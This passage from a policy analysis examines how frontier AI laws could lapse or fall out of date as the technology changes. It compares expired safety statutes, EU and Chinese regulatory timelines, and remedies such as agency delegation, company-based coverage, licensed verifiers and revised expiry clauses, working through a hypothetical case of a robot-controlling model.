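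The companies that kept scanning already had the software and wanted to use it. Companies that shared cyber warnings also had reason to continue, because they benefit from the warnings they receive. Chemical companies wanted to continue too, but they couldn't check a government watchlist or inspect themselves in a way that outsiders would trust. The damage lasted longest where the expired law had relied on something that only the government could do and that no other statute authorized.

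Disagreement about a law's content sometimes led to a better-considered replacement. The EU excluded encrypted messages, and Congress rewrote the export law, though it took 17 years. The chemical and cyber laws had broad support, and their expiry dates have so far led to little revision. The chemical program got no Senate vote on its merits, and the cyber law's extensions have mainly changed its end date. A deadline can force legislators to settle a disagreement, but it is a poor way to improve a law that most of them already support and can't find time to pass.

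These cases also qualify the finding that renewal works best when an organized group wants to keep the law. Chemical manufacturers and most of the American business lobby asked Congress to renew these two laws. Their support helped produce large majorities, but it couldn't overcome one senator's objection in the last week or end a government shutdown.

### How these cases were chosen

All four laws concerned safety or security, and each left enough of a public record to show what happened after it expired. Because this section includes only laws that lapsed, it can't show how often such laws lapse. Working that out would require a full count of renewal deadlines, which nobody has.

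A proper count would have to include close calls and laws that legislators renewed on time, such as the terrorism insurance program. Counting only the laws that lapsed would make expiry dates look more dangerous than they are. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies, came within hours of expiring in April 2026 while House Republicans argued about warrants (Grayer 2026, *FISA*).

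The cases probably overstate the typical harm as well, because a lapse that nobody notices produces no agency estimates, lawsuits or trade press coverage. It is also unclear whether to count laws or deadlines. The cyber law lapsed at two of its first three deadlines, while the chemical program got through many before it lapsed at one.

Even without a reliable rate, the number of deadlines clearly matters. If a law has a chance *p* of lapsing at each deadline, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one lapse over *n* deadlines is

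1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The hypothetical cost comparison assumed a 20 percent chance of a lapse. A frontier AI law with a three-year term would face four deadlines in 12 years. If each deadline independently carried that 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one lapse would be 59 percent. Real deadlines aren't independent, since a legislature that has just renewed a law may find it easier to do so again, but short extensions still create more chances for a lapse.

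### What a frontier AI law would share with them

A lapse would affect each of a frontier AI law's duties differently. Publishing a safety framework resembles scanning messages, because companies already know how to do it and could continue for their own reasons. Reporting incidents to the government is closer to sharing cyber warnings, because a developer might continue, but its lawyers would worry that a plaintiff could use the report against it. Government-licensed audits resemble the chemical inspections, because companies couldn't do the government's part themselves.

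The emergency powers that kept export controls in force would fill only part of the gap left by an expired AI law. They apply to transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so a president might use them to keep a model away from foreign users, but they are a weak basis for ordering an American company to let auditors examine a model it uses at home. President Biden's 2023 order instead used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the largest models, but most of that act also has an expiry date.

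Under the June draft, state laws would be the more natural substitute if states could still enforce them after three years of preemption. None of the four lapsed laws had a backup quite like that.

The fight over renewal would probably resemble the European one, since legislators already disagree about preemption and about how much to ask of developers. A revised law is therefore more likely than it was for the chemical program, but the lapse could also be longer. The EU took 17 weeks to replace its exemption, even though the voting rule at the final stage favored passage. If AI models' time horizon doubled every four months, the best models could handle tasks about twice as long after a similar delay.

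## Coverage gaps when AI technology changes mid-term

A law can stop protecting people before it expires if developers start building dangerous systems that its definition doesn't cover. Distillation and heavy computing when a model is used already make the 10^26 threshold less reliable. Three bigger changes would make other parts of the definition less reliable too: models that keep learning after release, models that learn from video or physical action instead of text, and strong models that need far less training compute.

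### Models that keep learning after release

Developers today train a model, release it and leave its weights unchanged until the next version. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing as people used the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains that current models are mostly static because they tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reported that the coding company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, but that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use.

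According to *Beyond Training* (2026), compute rules impose duties on developers when a training run is complete. California's SB 53 is more flexible. It covers developers as soon as they start to train a frontier model, and it requires a transparency report by the time of release. But the law was still written on the assumption that training ends and a release follows.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts operations from the original training run and any later "material modifications the developer applies" toward the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. Suppose a model used 9 × 10^25 operations before its release, and continual learning adds 10^24 a month. If the developer runs the updates, the total passes 10^26 in the eleventh month. The model then becomes a frontier model without any release to trigger a transparency report.

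The law also requires a report for a "substantially modified version," but a model that changes daily may never differ much from the previous day's version, even if a year of updates gives it dangerous new abilities. Large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

The words "the developer applies" leave a different gap if each customer has a separate copy that learns. Wilf-Townsend imagines a drug company or university laboratory whose ordinary work gradually teaches a model to be better at helping with biological weapons. The customer's computing wouldn't count toward the developer's total, and the customer wouldn't be a frontier developer unless it used more than 10^26 operations itself.

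EU guidelines deal better with updates by the developer. They treat a company's later work on its model as part of the same lifecycle, even after release, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Anyone else normally takes on duties only by modifying the model with more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations, probably far more than a customer's everyday use would add.

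### World models

A world model learns to predict how a scene will change, often in response to an action, whereas a language model learns to predict text. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and could then plan simple movements for a robot arm. A much stronger successor might run laboratory equipment without producing any text.

California's basic definition of an AI model would cover a robot controller, because the definition includes outputs that influence physical environments. But a foundation model must also be "designed for generality of output," and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether a robot controller meets that requirement. The controller produces only movements, although those movements might accomplish thousands of different tasks.

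The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more explicit about language. Under their test, a model should count as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities."

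A world model that turns written prompts into video would pass this test, but one that produces only robot movements would fail. The guidelines also give the example of a model trained specifically on "weather patterns or physical systems", which falls outside the law if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. They make an exception for a model that fails the test but proves to be general. The EU could therefore regulate a general world model without new legislation, though its developer might at first assume the law didn't apply.

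Even a definition based on danger can contain details specific to an older technology. The broad standard in President Biden's 2023 executive order also required a model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters" (its internal numbers), as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows. V-JEPA 2 has about 1.2 billion parameters, so a successor of that size would have fallen outside the standard however much harm it could do.

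### Strong models that need less compute

Better training methods attack only the number in the definition. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If it halves every *h* months, a model that now needs 10^26 operations will need, after *t* months,

10^26 × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, matching a model trained at today's threshold would take about 4 × 10^24 operations by the end of a three-year term, roughly one twenty-third of the threshold. Epoch's range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which puts the figure between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match that model in 2029 with less than a fifth of the compute and have no duties under the law for the new model.

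A sudden improvement in one field could open a gap much faster. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^23 operations might then perform a dangerous biological task as well as one trained with 10^26. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but California, New York and Illinois did not copy that threshold.

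How much this gap matters depends on whether legislators want to monitor the newest abilities or prevent a fixed harm. Developers will probably use some of the compute they save to train stronger models, so the most advanced ones may stay above 10^26 operations. But the existence of better models in 2029 won't make a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen any safer.

The EU's broader definition has a similar problem. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, praises the AI Act for defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models instead of by a fixed figure. This keeps the law focused on the frontier, but a dangerous model could fall outside the definition because its competitors had improved, unless its compute or a Commission decision kept it in.

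### Who expects these changes

Falling compute requirements are the least controversial of the three. Maldonado expects them to keep falling, which would leave some capable models uncovered, while growing investment pushes many harmless models over the threshold. A law could therefore miss a dangerous model even if it covered 200 others.

Opinions differ more about the other two changes, continual learning and robotics. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, say both may weaken rules based on testing models before release, but they don't say when. They expect rules about models to remain important in the coming years, and they consider the possibility that model quality will remain the main limit on what AI can do. The robots they describe are mostly controlled by language models or close relatives, so robotics could advance a long way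 without making language models obsolete.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is pursuing a bigger technical change. After arguing for years that language models alone cannot reach human-level intelligence, he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. Wilf-Townsend says continual learning may never happen or may turn out to be harmless.

Legislators probably can't settle these disputes by watching where companies spend money. Leicht argues that nobody could have used public information about computing clusters to predict the recent shift to reasoning models, because the same chips can serve almost any approach. Research papers give only a rough warning, and some new methods become public only once they are in a product. A legislature should therefore expect to learn about a major change late, which makes its reaction time important.

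### How fast the EU and China reacted to ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and it reportedly reached 100 million users within two months.

| Months after ChatGPT's release | EU | China |
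|---|---|---|
| 4 | Negotiations continue | Regulator publishes draft rules on generative AI |
| 8 | Negotiations continue | Interim rules take effect (August 2023) |
| 12 | Negotiators agree on the AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models | |
| 20 | The Act enters into force | |
| 32 | Duties for general-purpose models apply (August 2025) | |
| 44 | The Commission can enforce them, including with fines (August 2026) | |

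Companies that put models on the EU market before the AI Act's duties for them began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, 56 months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies therefore get the most time for models that were already in use.

EU negotiators spent only about 12 of the 44 months reaching a deal. Formal votes and publication took another eight. The remaining two years gave companies time to prepare and the Commission time to build up its enforcement.

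European governments had also noticed the gap before most of the public did. The joint negotiating position they adopted a week after ChatGPT's release contained provisions on general-purpose AI. But they still had to reach an agreement with the European Parliament, and they disagreed among themselves. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed special tiers of duties for general-purpose models, saying that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

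China's internet regulator and six other government bodies issued the Chinese rules under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, so they didn't need a vote in the national legislature. Officials also already had rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, including a system for registering algorithms, and could extend these to chatbots without inventing a new kind of regulation.

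The Chinese rules also had a simpler aim. They apply to services offered to the public and deal mainly with content, training data, labeling and personal information. They did not require developers to work out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials softened some demands in the final version in response to public comments, but the process gave companies and citizens far fewer ways to block or rewrite the rules than the European one did. The rules are called "interim" but have no expiry date.

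The EU is the better guide to what Congress might do, since a federal AI law also needs agreement between separate institutions that can block one another. In one respect, the European timeline understates how long it would take to update an enacted law, because the technology changed while the AI Act was still a draft and negotiators could add a chapter to it. If ChatGPT had appeared a year after the Act became law, the Commission would probably have had to propose an amendment and restart the legislative process.

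The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold without a new law, but it won't necessarily do so quickly. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

### How long a gap would last under an expiring law

Suppose a frontier AI law has a term of *T* years, a major technical change comes at a random moment during the term, and Congress corrects the definition only at renewal. On average the change comes halfway through, so the wait for renewal is *T*/2. If the new definition takes another *d* years to come into effect, then

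average wait = *T*/2 + *d*.

With a three-year term and a six-month delay, the average gap is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 years. The gap would be six months for a change just before renewal and three and a half years for a change just after enactment.

The average wait of two years is eight months shorter than in the EU, where new duties applied 32 months after ChatGPT's release. But that average assumes a delay of six months, which is short. The June draft gave developers a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks, and a year's delay at renewal would raise the average wait to 30 months. If Congress took 20 months, as the EU did between a political deal and the duties taking effect, the average would be 38 months, longer than the EU's wait.

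The formula also assumes that Congress could respond to a change that happened the day before the vote. Suppose it needs *c* years to understand a change and write a new definition. A change in the last *c* years of the term would miss the renewal and wait for the next one, *T* years later. The chance of this is *c*/*T*, and it adds *T* years, so the average wait rises by *c*. EU negotiators needed about a year. If Congress also took a year, and there were a six-month delay, the average wait under a three-year law would be three years.

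Cutting the term from three years to 18 months shortens the average coverage gap by only nine months, because it reduces only the wait for renewal. If Congress still needed a year to prepare and the new definition took six months to take effect, the gap would average two years and three months.

Legislators may also renew a law without changing its definition, as Congress did with the law on undetectable guns. If each renewal has an independent chance *r* of correcting the definition, the outdated definition lasts an average of (1 − *r*)/*r* extra terms. At *r* = 0.5, that is one extra term, or three years.

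The table changes one assumption at a time. All of the assumptions are invented except the European dates.

| Case | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Three-year term, six-month delay | 2 years |
| Delay of a year instead of six months | 2.5 years |
| Congress needs a year to prepare | 3 years |
| Half of renewals leave the definition unchanged | 5 years |
| 20 percent chance of a two-year lapse | 2.4 years |
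| Congress amends early half the time, a year after the change or at renewal if that comes sooner | About 1.7 years |
| EU after ChatGPT, until duties applied | 2.7 years |
| EU after ChatGPT, until the Commission could enforce them | 3.7 years |

A 20% chance of a two-year lapse adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 years to the average coverage gap. A lapse also does more damage than a coverage gap of the same length, because the law then applies to no models at all, not even the older ones it describes.

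Early amendment helps most when a change comes soon after enactment, with renewal still years away. But an expiry date might make early amendment less likely, because legislators could tell anyone who complained about the definition to wait for the renewal. A permanent law has no scheduled renewal, so legislators would have to amend it to fix the definition.

California's SB 53 is permanent, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can make those changes. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the annual recommendations, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

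### When a law covers a system but its duties don't fit

Supporters of broad definitions argue that a law written around functions or effects would avoid these waits. The EU tried this approach first. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the AI Act's original framework defined AI systems in technology-neutral terms and put most of the responsibility on the companies that provide them.

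The 2021 proposal's definition of AI was broad enough to cover ChatGPT, but the heaviest duties depended on a system's intended use, such as sorting job applications or marking exams, and people could use ChatGPT for almost anything. If the proposal had become law unchanged, OpenAI would have had to tell people they were talking to a machine, but it would have had few other duties until someone turned the model into a product for a listed use.

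*Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) concludes that the special rules for general-purpose models made the Act more future-proof, even though they departed from neutrality. Ojanen argues that a legislature should ask whether a provision widens or narrows the law's reach as technology changes, rather than whether it is neutral. This test is useful, but the example gives only modest support to narrow drafting. Negotiators wrote the special rules after they had seen the technology, so the example is better evidence for timely correction than for foresight.

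The three possible changes would also cause different problems for a law's duties, even if the definition covered every system.

| Duty | Learning after release | World model | Strong model with less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Results go out of date as the model learns | Tests made of written questions may not work | Fits |
| Publish a report at release | Unclear when the next report is due | Mostly fits | Fits |
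| Protect the weights from theft | Harder if customers hold their own changed copies | Fits | Fits |
| Report serious incidents | Fits, but the developer may not see what happens to customers' copies | Fits | Fits |

A broad definition would work well for strong models that need less compute, because those models are otherwise much like today's. A law aimed at any system that could help a novice make a biological weapon would cover them, and existing tests would still be useful. Developers would still find it hard to know in advance whether such a standard applied to them.

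A broader law would solve only part of the problem with world models. Suppose the law covered every dangerous AI system and required developers to test whether a model gives expert answers about pathogens. A model that controls laboratory robots might pass because it can't answer questions at all. Its developer could then truthfully report that it had complied, even though no one had checked whether the robots could make the pathogen. The developer would also have paid for a test that provided no useful information about the model.

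A broad definition would help least with continual learning, since many of the models would already be covered. A model that starts above 10^26 operations stays above it whatever it learns later. But a test before release shows only how the model behaved at the time. Wilf-Townsend adds that developers would lose some control over what their models become, while customers would gain control without the expertise to use it safely. Redefining "frontier model" wouldn't settle whether the developer or the customer should have to test the changed copy.

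Writing suitable duties can also take longer than deciding which systems to cover. EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. Nearly 1,000 participants then helped work out what the developers of those models should do, and the final code of practice appeared 19 months after the agreement. When renewing the law, Congress could lower a compute threshold by changing one number, but it couldn't require a reliable test for a continually learning model if nobody had invented one.

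## Ways to close the gaps

Suppose a 36-month law has a threshold of 10^26 operations. In month 14, a developer discovers that its new model can guide laboratory robots through every step of making a dangerous virus. The developer trained the model on video and robot movements with 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold, and the model produces no text. The law doesn't require anyone to test this model, report on it or protect its weights. If Congress corrects the definition at renewal and the correction takes effect six months later, the law won't cover the model until month 42, which is 28 months after the discovery.

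Some remedies work only for certain developers, so the examples below use two. One is a large laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on AI and already has a model above 10^26. The other is a startup that spends $50 million a year and has trained nothing else.

### Yearly advice in California

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limits that review to "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The review leaves out "foundation model," which might not cover a robot controller, and "critical safety incident," which fits the 2026 break-ins poorly.

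The department must also favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Numbers such as training compute meet these criteria better than tests of dangerous ability do. Outsiders usually can't check compute figures now, so the department also has reason to recommend that developers publish them.

In the month-14 case, the next report would be due on January 1, 2029, in month 18. A bill passed that year would normally take effect on January 1, 2030, in month 30. This system keeps the decision with elected legislators and never lets the law lapse. But it puts no pressure on them to act, because the old definition continues if they ignore the report.

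### The EU's power to change its threshold

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold without proposing a new law. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, although "when necessary" gives the Commission wide discretion over when to act.

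*Chapter XI Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either institution can block the change within three months, or extend that period by another three. If the Commission spent six months preparing a change after month 14, the change could take effect in month 23, or in month 26 if the period were extended.

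The Commission has been slow to use this power. By July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). An internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The official text of July 27, 2026 still had the figure negotiators agreed on in December 2023.

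Raising the threshold would reduce outdated burdens but would not cover the robot model. To cover it, the Commission would have to cut the threshold by more than half, which would also bring in many ordinary models.

The Commission can instead designate a single model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* lists factors the Commission should consider, including the model's training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. Under the Service Desk's guidance on AI agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission can also update the list of factors, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. The scientific panel had a chair and vice-chair by November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

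Designation suits an unusual model much better than a new threshold does. If the Commission needed four months to examine the robot model, it could designate the model in month 18. But a developer can't tell in advance whether the Commission will designate its model, although it can ask for a reassessment afterwards.

### Definitions that move with the frontier

The AI Act's relative definition covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, so there is no numerical threshold to update.

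A study for the Commission's research centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes measuring capability by combining the results of many existing tests. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a statistical method called principal components analysis can summarize most of the differences among models in one or a few scores. If five models had combined scores of 96, 95, 93, 70 and 40, a regulator could reasonably treat the top three as the frontier, but it would still have to choose a cutoff between 70 and 93.

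The robot model would do badly on written tests or be unable to take them. It might not qualify as a general-purpose model, which must display "significant generality" under the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A relative definition therefore tracks the frontier of general ability well but covers specialized dangers poorly.

### What Congress could leave to an agency

Congress could give a federal agency powers like the Commission's, but American law makes them harder to use. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, respond to public comments, and publish the final version at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. White House review typically adds several months for economically important rules.

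*Legal Considerations* notes that Congress can speed up rulemaking by setting deadlines or shortening the comment process, and that an agency can skip steps if it has "good cause." The Commerce Department's export control bureau did this in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling advanced AI chips to China. With the same urgency, an agency might cover the robot model in three months, by month 17. An ordinary rule might take a year, until month 26.

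The agency would also need authority to change more than the compute threshold. If Congress had authorized only that, the agency could lower the threshold but couldn't add a test for dangerous abilities. Courts sometimes accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute even when others disagreed with it. In 2010, for example, the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower wasn't small, but a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading. Since *Loper Bright*, courts decide for themselves which reading is better, unless Congress has clearly left the choice to the agency.

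A very broad grant of authority creates a different risk. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first applied by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law under which an agency regulates frontier models by compute for ten years. Then a new kind of AI system reaches cutting-edge abilities with little compute, and the agency adds a capability test. Even if Congress had told the agency to update the "technical conditions" as needed, a skeptical court might rule that the instruction wasn't clear enough to justify the expansion.

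The Constitution also limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over, but this nondelegation doctrine is a smaller obstacle. Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. In 2019 Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies the details, but the Court kept the intelligible principle test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

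Congress could reduce both risks by naming the kinds of change it expects. For example, it could authorize the agency to cover models below the compute threshold if tests show that they substantially help people make biological weapons. Congress should also specify which rules apply until the agency finishes its work. The final version of SB 1047 would have required a state agency to set new compute thresholds by 2027 and kept the original ones in force until it did, so a missed deadline would not have left the law without a definition.

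Delegation reduces political control, and the agency could use its power to tighten or loosen the rules. A new administration might raise the threshold or ignore the robot model. Congress could use the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to overturn a rule it disliked, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A developer can change its methods every year and still be the same company with a large research budget. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, therefore proposes that frontier AI laws cover companies instead of models. Its sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

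Ball and Ramakrishnan base their argument on a comparison between drugs and banks. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory usually doesn't make that drug riskier, so regulators approve individual drugs. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise much of what the bank does. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI laboratory is more like the bank. A thief could steal its research secrets, an employee could sabotage its safety systems, or the laboratory could run dozens of small models together as one powerful system. A rule about individual large models wouldn't cover any of these risks.

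If the large laboratory built the robot model, the law would already cover the company in month 14. The law could require the laboratory to disclose, at regular intervals, major new capabilities in the models it was training, storing or using, and especially risky decisions as it made them. With quarterly reports, the government would learn about the robot model by month 17 at the latest. The same schedule would help with continual learning, since nobody would have to decide when a changing model had become a new one.

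The sample clause still depends partly on technology, because it counts spending on "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" intended for a wide range of intellectual tasks. A laboratory that moved all its work to a very different method could argue that its spending no longer counted. But the law would still cover a laboratory that kept spending more than $1 billion a year on language models, and the laboratory's duties could extend to everything else it built.

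Covering the company helps only if those duties apply to all its models. California already sorts developers by revenue, but it requires large developers to write safety frameworks only for their frontier models. The robot model used too little compute to count as a frontier model, so the laboratory could leave it out of its framework.

One objection Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is that a developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. This reply is fairly convincing, and California's revenue test already counts affiliates together.

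The other, more serious objection is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies whose models have them. The startup in the example spends a twentieth of the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from misuse, and they think the largest developers would need special rules even then.

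They are wary of the alternative of covering any company whose models show dangerous abilities, because it could give developers a reason not to look for those abilities or disclose them. They accept that such a rule might be reasonable for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, if legislators write it cautiously. They also think a hybrid is worth considering, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law. This would keep the precise threshold and still cover the large laboratory's robot model.

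### Licensed verifiers

Another approach is to write the goal into law and let private experts change the tests. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed such a system in 2019, called "regulatory markets." The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar system of "independent verification organizations," a term the June draft and the FRONTIER Act also use.

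Suppose the law's goal was to keep any covered model from helping a novice make a biological weapon. A verifier that had relied on written questions would have to add experiments with laboratory robots, but Congress wouldn't have to act. If designing the experiments took six months, the verifier could examine the large laboratory's model by month 20.

This approach works well for outdated duties, which a new definition can't fix. It helps much less with coverage, because the law still has to specify which developers need a verifier. Fathom would make participation voluntary and offer some protection from lawsuits to developers who pass. The startup might want that protection, or it might decide the inspection costs too much.

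The government also has to judge how well verifiers do their job. A city can compare restaurant inspectors by counting cases of food poisoning, but the disasters AI verifiers are supposed to prevent, such as pandemics, are too rare for that kind of comparison. Developers who pay their own verifiers could also favor lenient ones, as with the Illinois audits. Credit rating agencies had similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis because banks paid them to rate mortgage securities. A regulator could retest a sample of models itself, but it would then need much of the expertise that the system was supposed to find outside government.

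### Safer expiry dates

Legislators who want to keep an expiry date can change what happens if they miss it. The simplest change is a temporary extension, which is roughly how the Commission's power to amend the AI Act works. That power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on the power nine months before it expires, so both institutions have six months to consider the report.

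Congress couldn't copy that clause exactly, because *Chadha* prevents one chamber from ending a law by itself. It could schedule a guaranteed vote on renewal for month 36 and have the law expire in month 48. An extra year would have covered both lapses of the cyber-information law and the 17-week gap in the EU's message-scanning exemption, but not the lapse of the chemical-plant program, which has now been without authority for more than three years.

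The extra year also weakens the deadline and keeps an outdated definition in force along with the rest of the law. If Congress used the full year before correcting the definition, the law wouldn't cover the robot model until month 54.

Staggered dates would let Congress reconsider the definition more often than the rest of the law. With a vote on the definition every 18 months, the first chance to cover the robot model would come in month 18, four months after its discovery. A Congress that needed a year to prepare would miss that vote and have to wait until month 36, which is no better than the original law. More votes also mean more deadlines to miss. If each deadline carried an independent 20 percent chance of a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse over 12 years would rise from 59 percent with four deadlines to 83 percent with eight. Keeping the old definition in force until Congress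 replaces it, as SB 1047 did for agency delays, would prevent these lapses.

The law could require an early review after a serious incident, or after credible evidence that a model below the threshold had a dangerous ability. An agency would have to report to Congress within 60 days, and the law would guarantee a vote within a year. The robot model would trigger this review in month 14. Congress would vote by month 26, and the new definition would take effect in month 32, ten months earlier than under the original law.

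A trigger based on California's definition of a critical safety incident might not have started a review after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If the trigger were too loose, Congress would hold reviews constantly and stop taking them seriously. An agency that had to certify the event might also hesitate, since it would be admitting that its own rules had missed something.

A small duty to report incidents, kept even if the rest of the law expires, would help officials notice such events. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical incidents involving foundation models below the threshold but doesn't require it. Congress could require a report from AI developers of any size whose system seriously injured someone or broke into an outside computer without permission. This duty would cover the startup from the beginning and require little of companies that never had an incident.

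A report of an injury or break-in comes too late to prevent the damage. Congress could also require developers to report dangerous abilities before anyone is hurt, but a small company could avoid that duty by not testing for them. A rule about injuries or break-ins is harder to avoid because victims can report them too.

The most forceful option is to make the rules stricter if a deadline passes. Congress did this in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for a long list of hazardous wastes in stages and banned land disposal of any waste that still had no standard by May 1990. The ban gave waste producers, who would normally have welcomed delay, a strong reason to want the rules finished. The agency issued the last group of standards at the deadline.

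That threat was aimed at an agency's delay, so there was no renewal vote that senators could block to get stricter rules. Congress could do the same with a compute threshold. For instance, the law could halve the threshold each year unless an agency explains why it should be a different number. After three years without agency action, the threshold would be 1.25 × 10^25. That would still be too high to cover the robot model, and it would bring many harmless models under the law.

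A stricter default would cover the robot model only if Congress had written the default in terms of dangerous abilities. It could then take effect in month 36 without another vote, but developers would have to work with the kind of broad standard that the narrow definition was meant to avoid.

### The month-14 case compared

The table assumes that Congress needs a year to prepare a new definition, that a new federal statute takes effect six months later, and that every vote succeeds. The agency, Commission and verifier dates use the invented preparation times above. Each figure is the number of months from July 2027 until the law would first cover the robot model.

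| Design | Large laboratory | Startup | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three-year law | 42 | 42 | Congress |
| California's yearly recommendations | 30, if the model counts as a foundation model | Same | Department of Technology, then the legislature and governor |
| EU change to the compute threshold | 23 to 26, if the model counts as general-purpose | Same | Commission; Parliament or the Council can block it |
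| EU designation of one model | 18, if the model counts as general-purpose | Same | Commission |
| Definition relative to the best models | Probably never | Probably never | Regulator, to measure capability |
| US agency with broad authority | 17 by emergency rule, 26 by ordinary rule | Same | Agency, and courts if someone sues |
| Company-based law | 14 | Not until it spends $1 billion a year | Developer |
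| Licensed verifiers | 20, if the goal applies to all its models | Only if it volunteers | Verifier |
| One-year extension | 42, or 54 if Congress uses the extra year | Same | Congress |
| Vote on the definition every 18 months | 42, or 24 if Congress prepares in four months | Same | Congress |
| Early review | 32 | 32 | Agency, then Congress |
| Permanent duty to report incidents | 14, but only for incidents | Same | Developer |
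| Stricter default | 36, if the default is about dangerous abilities | Same | Nobody, once the law is in force |

The gap between agencies and Congress comes partly from these assumptions. If developers also needed six months to prepare for an ordinary agency rule, that rule would apply from month 32, the same month as the early review. A lawsuit could delay it further.

Most of the dates also hold only if officials learn about the robot model as soon as its developer does. If the startup kept quiet for a year, the Commission, the American agency and an early review would all start a year late. Under a company-based law, the large laboratory would have to disclose the model even if no official had heard of it.

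A legislature could combine several of these designs. A company-based law would cover the large laboratory immediately, and a permanent reporting duty would apply to the startup if something went wrong. To supervise the startup before then, an agency would need the power to designate individual models, much as the Commission can. The startup would then not find out that the law covered it until it had built the model, so it would lose the advance notice a compute threshold provides.
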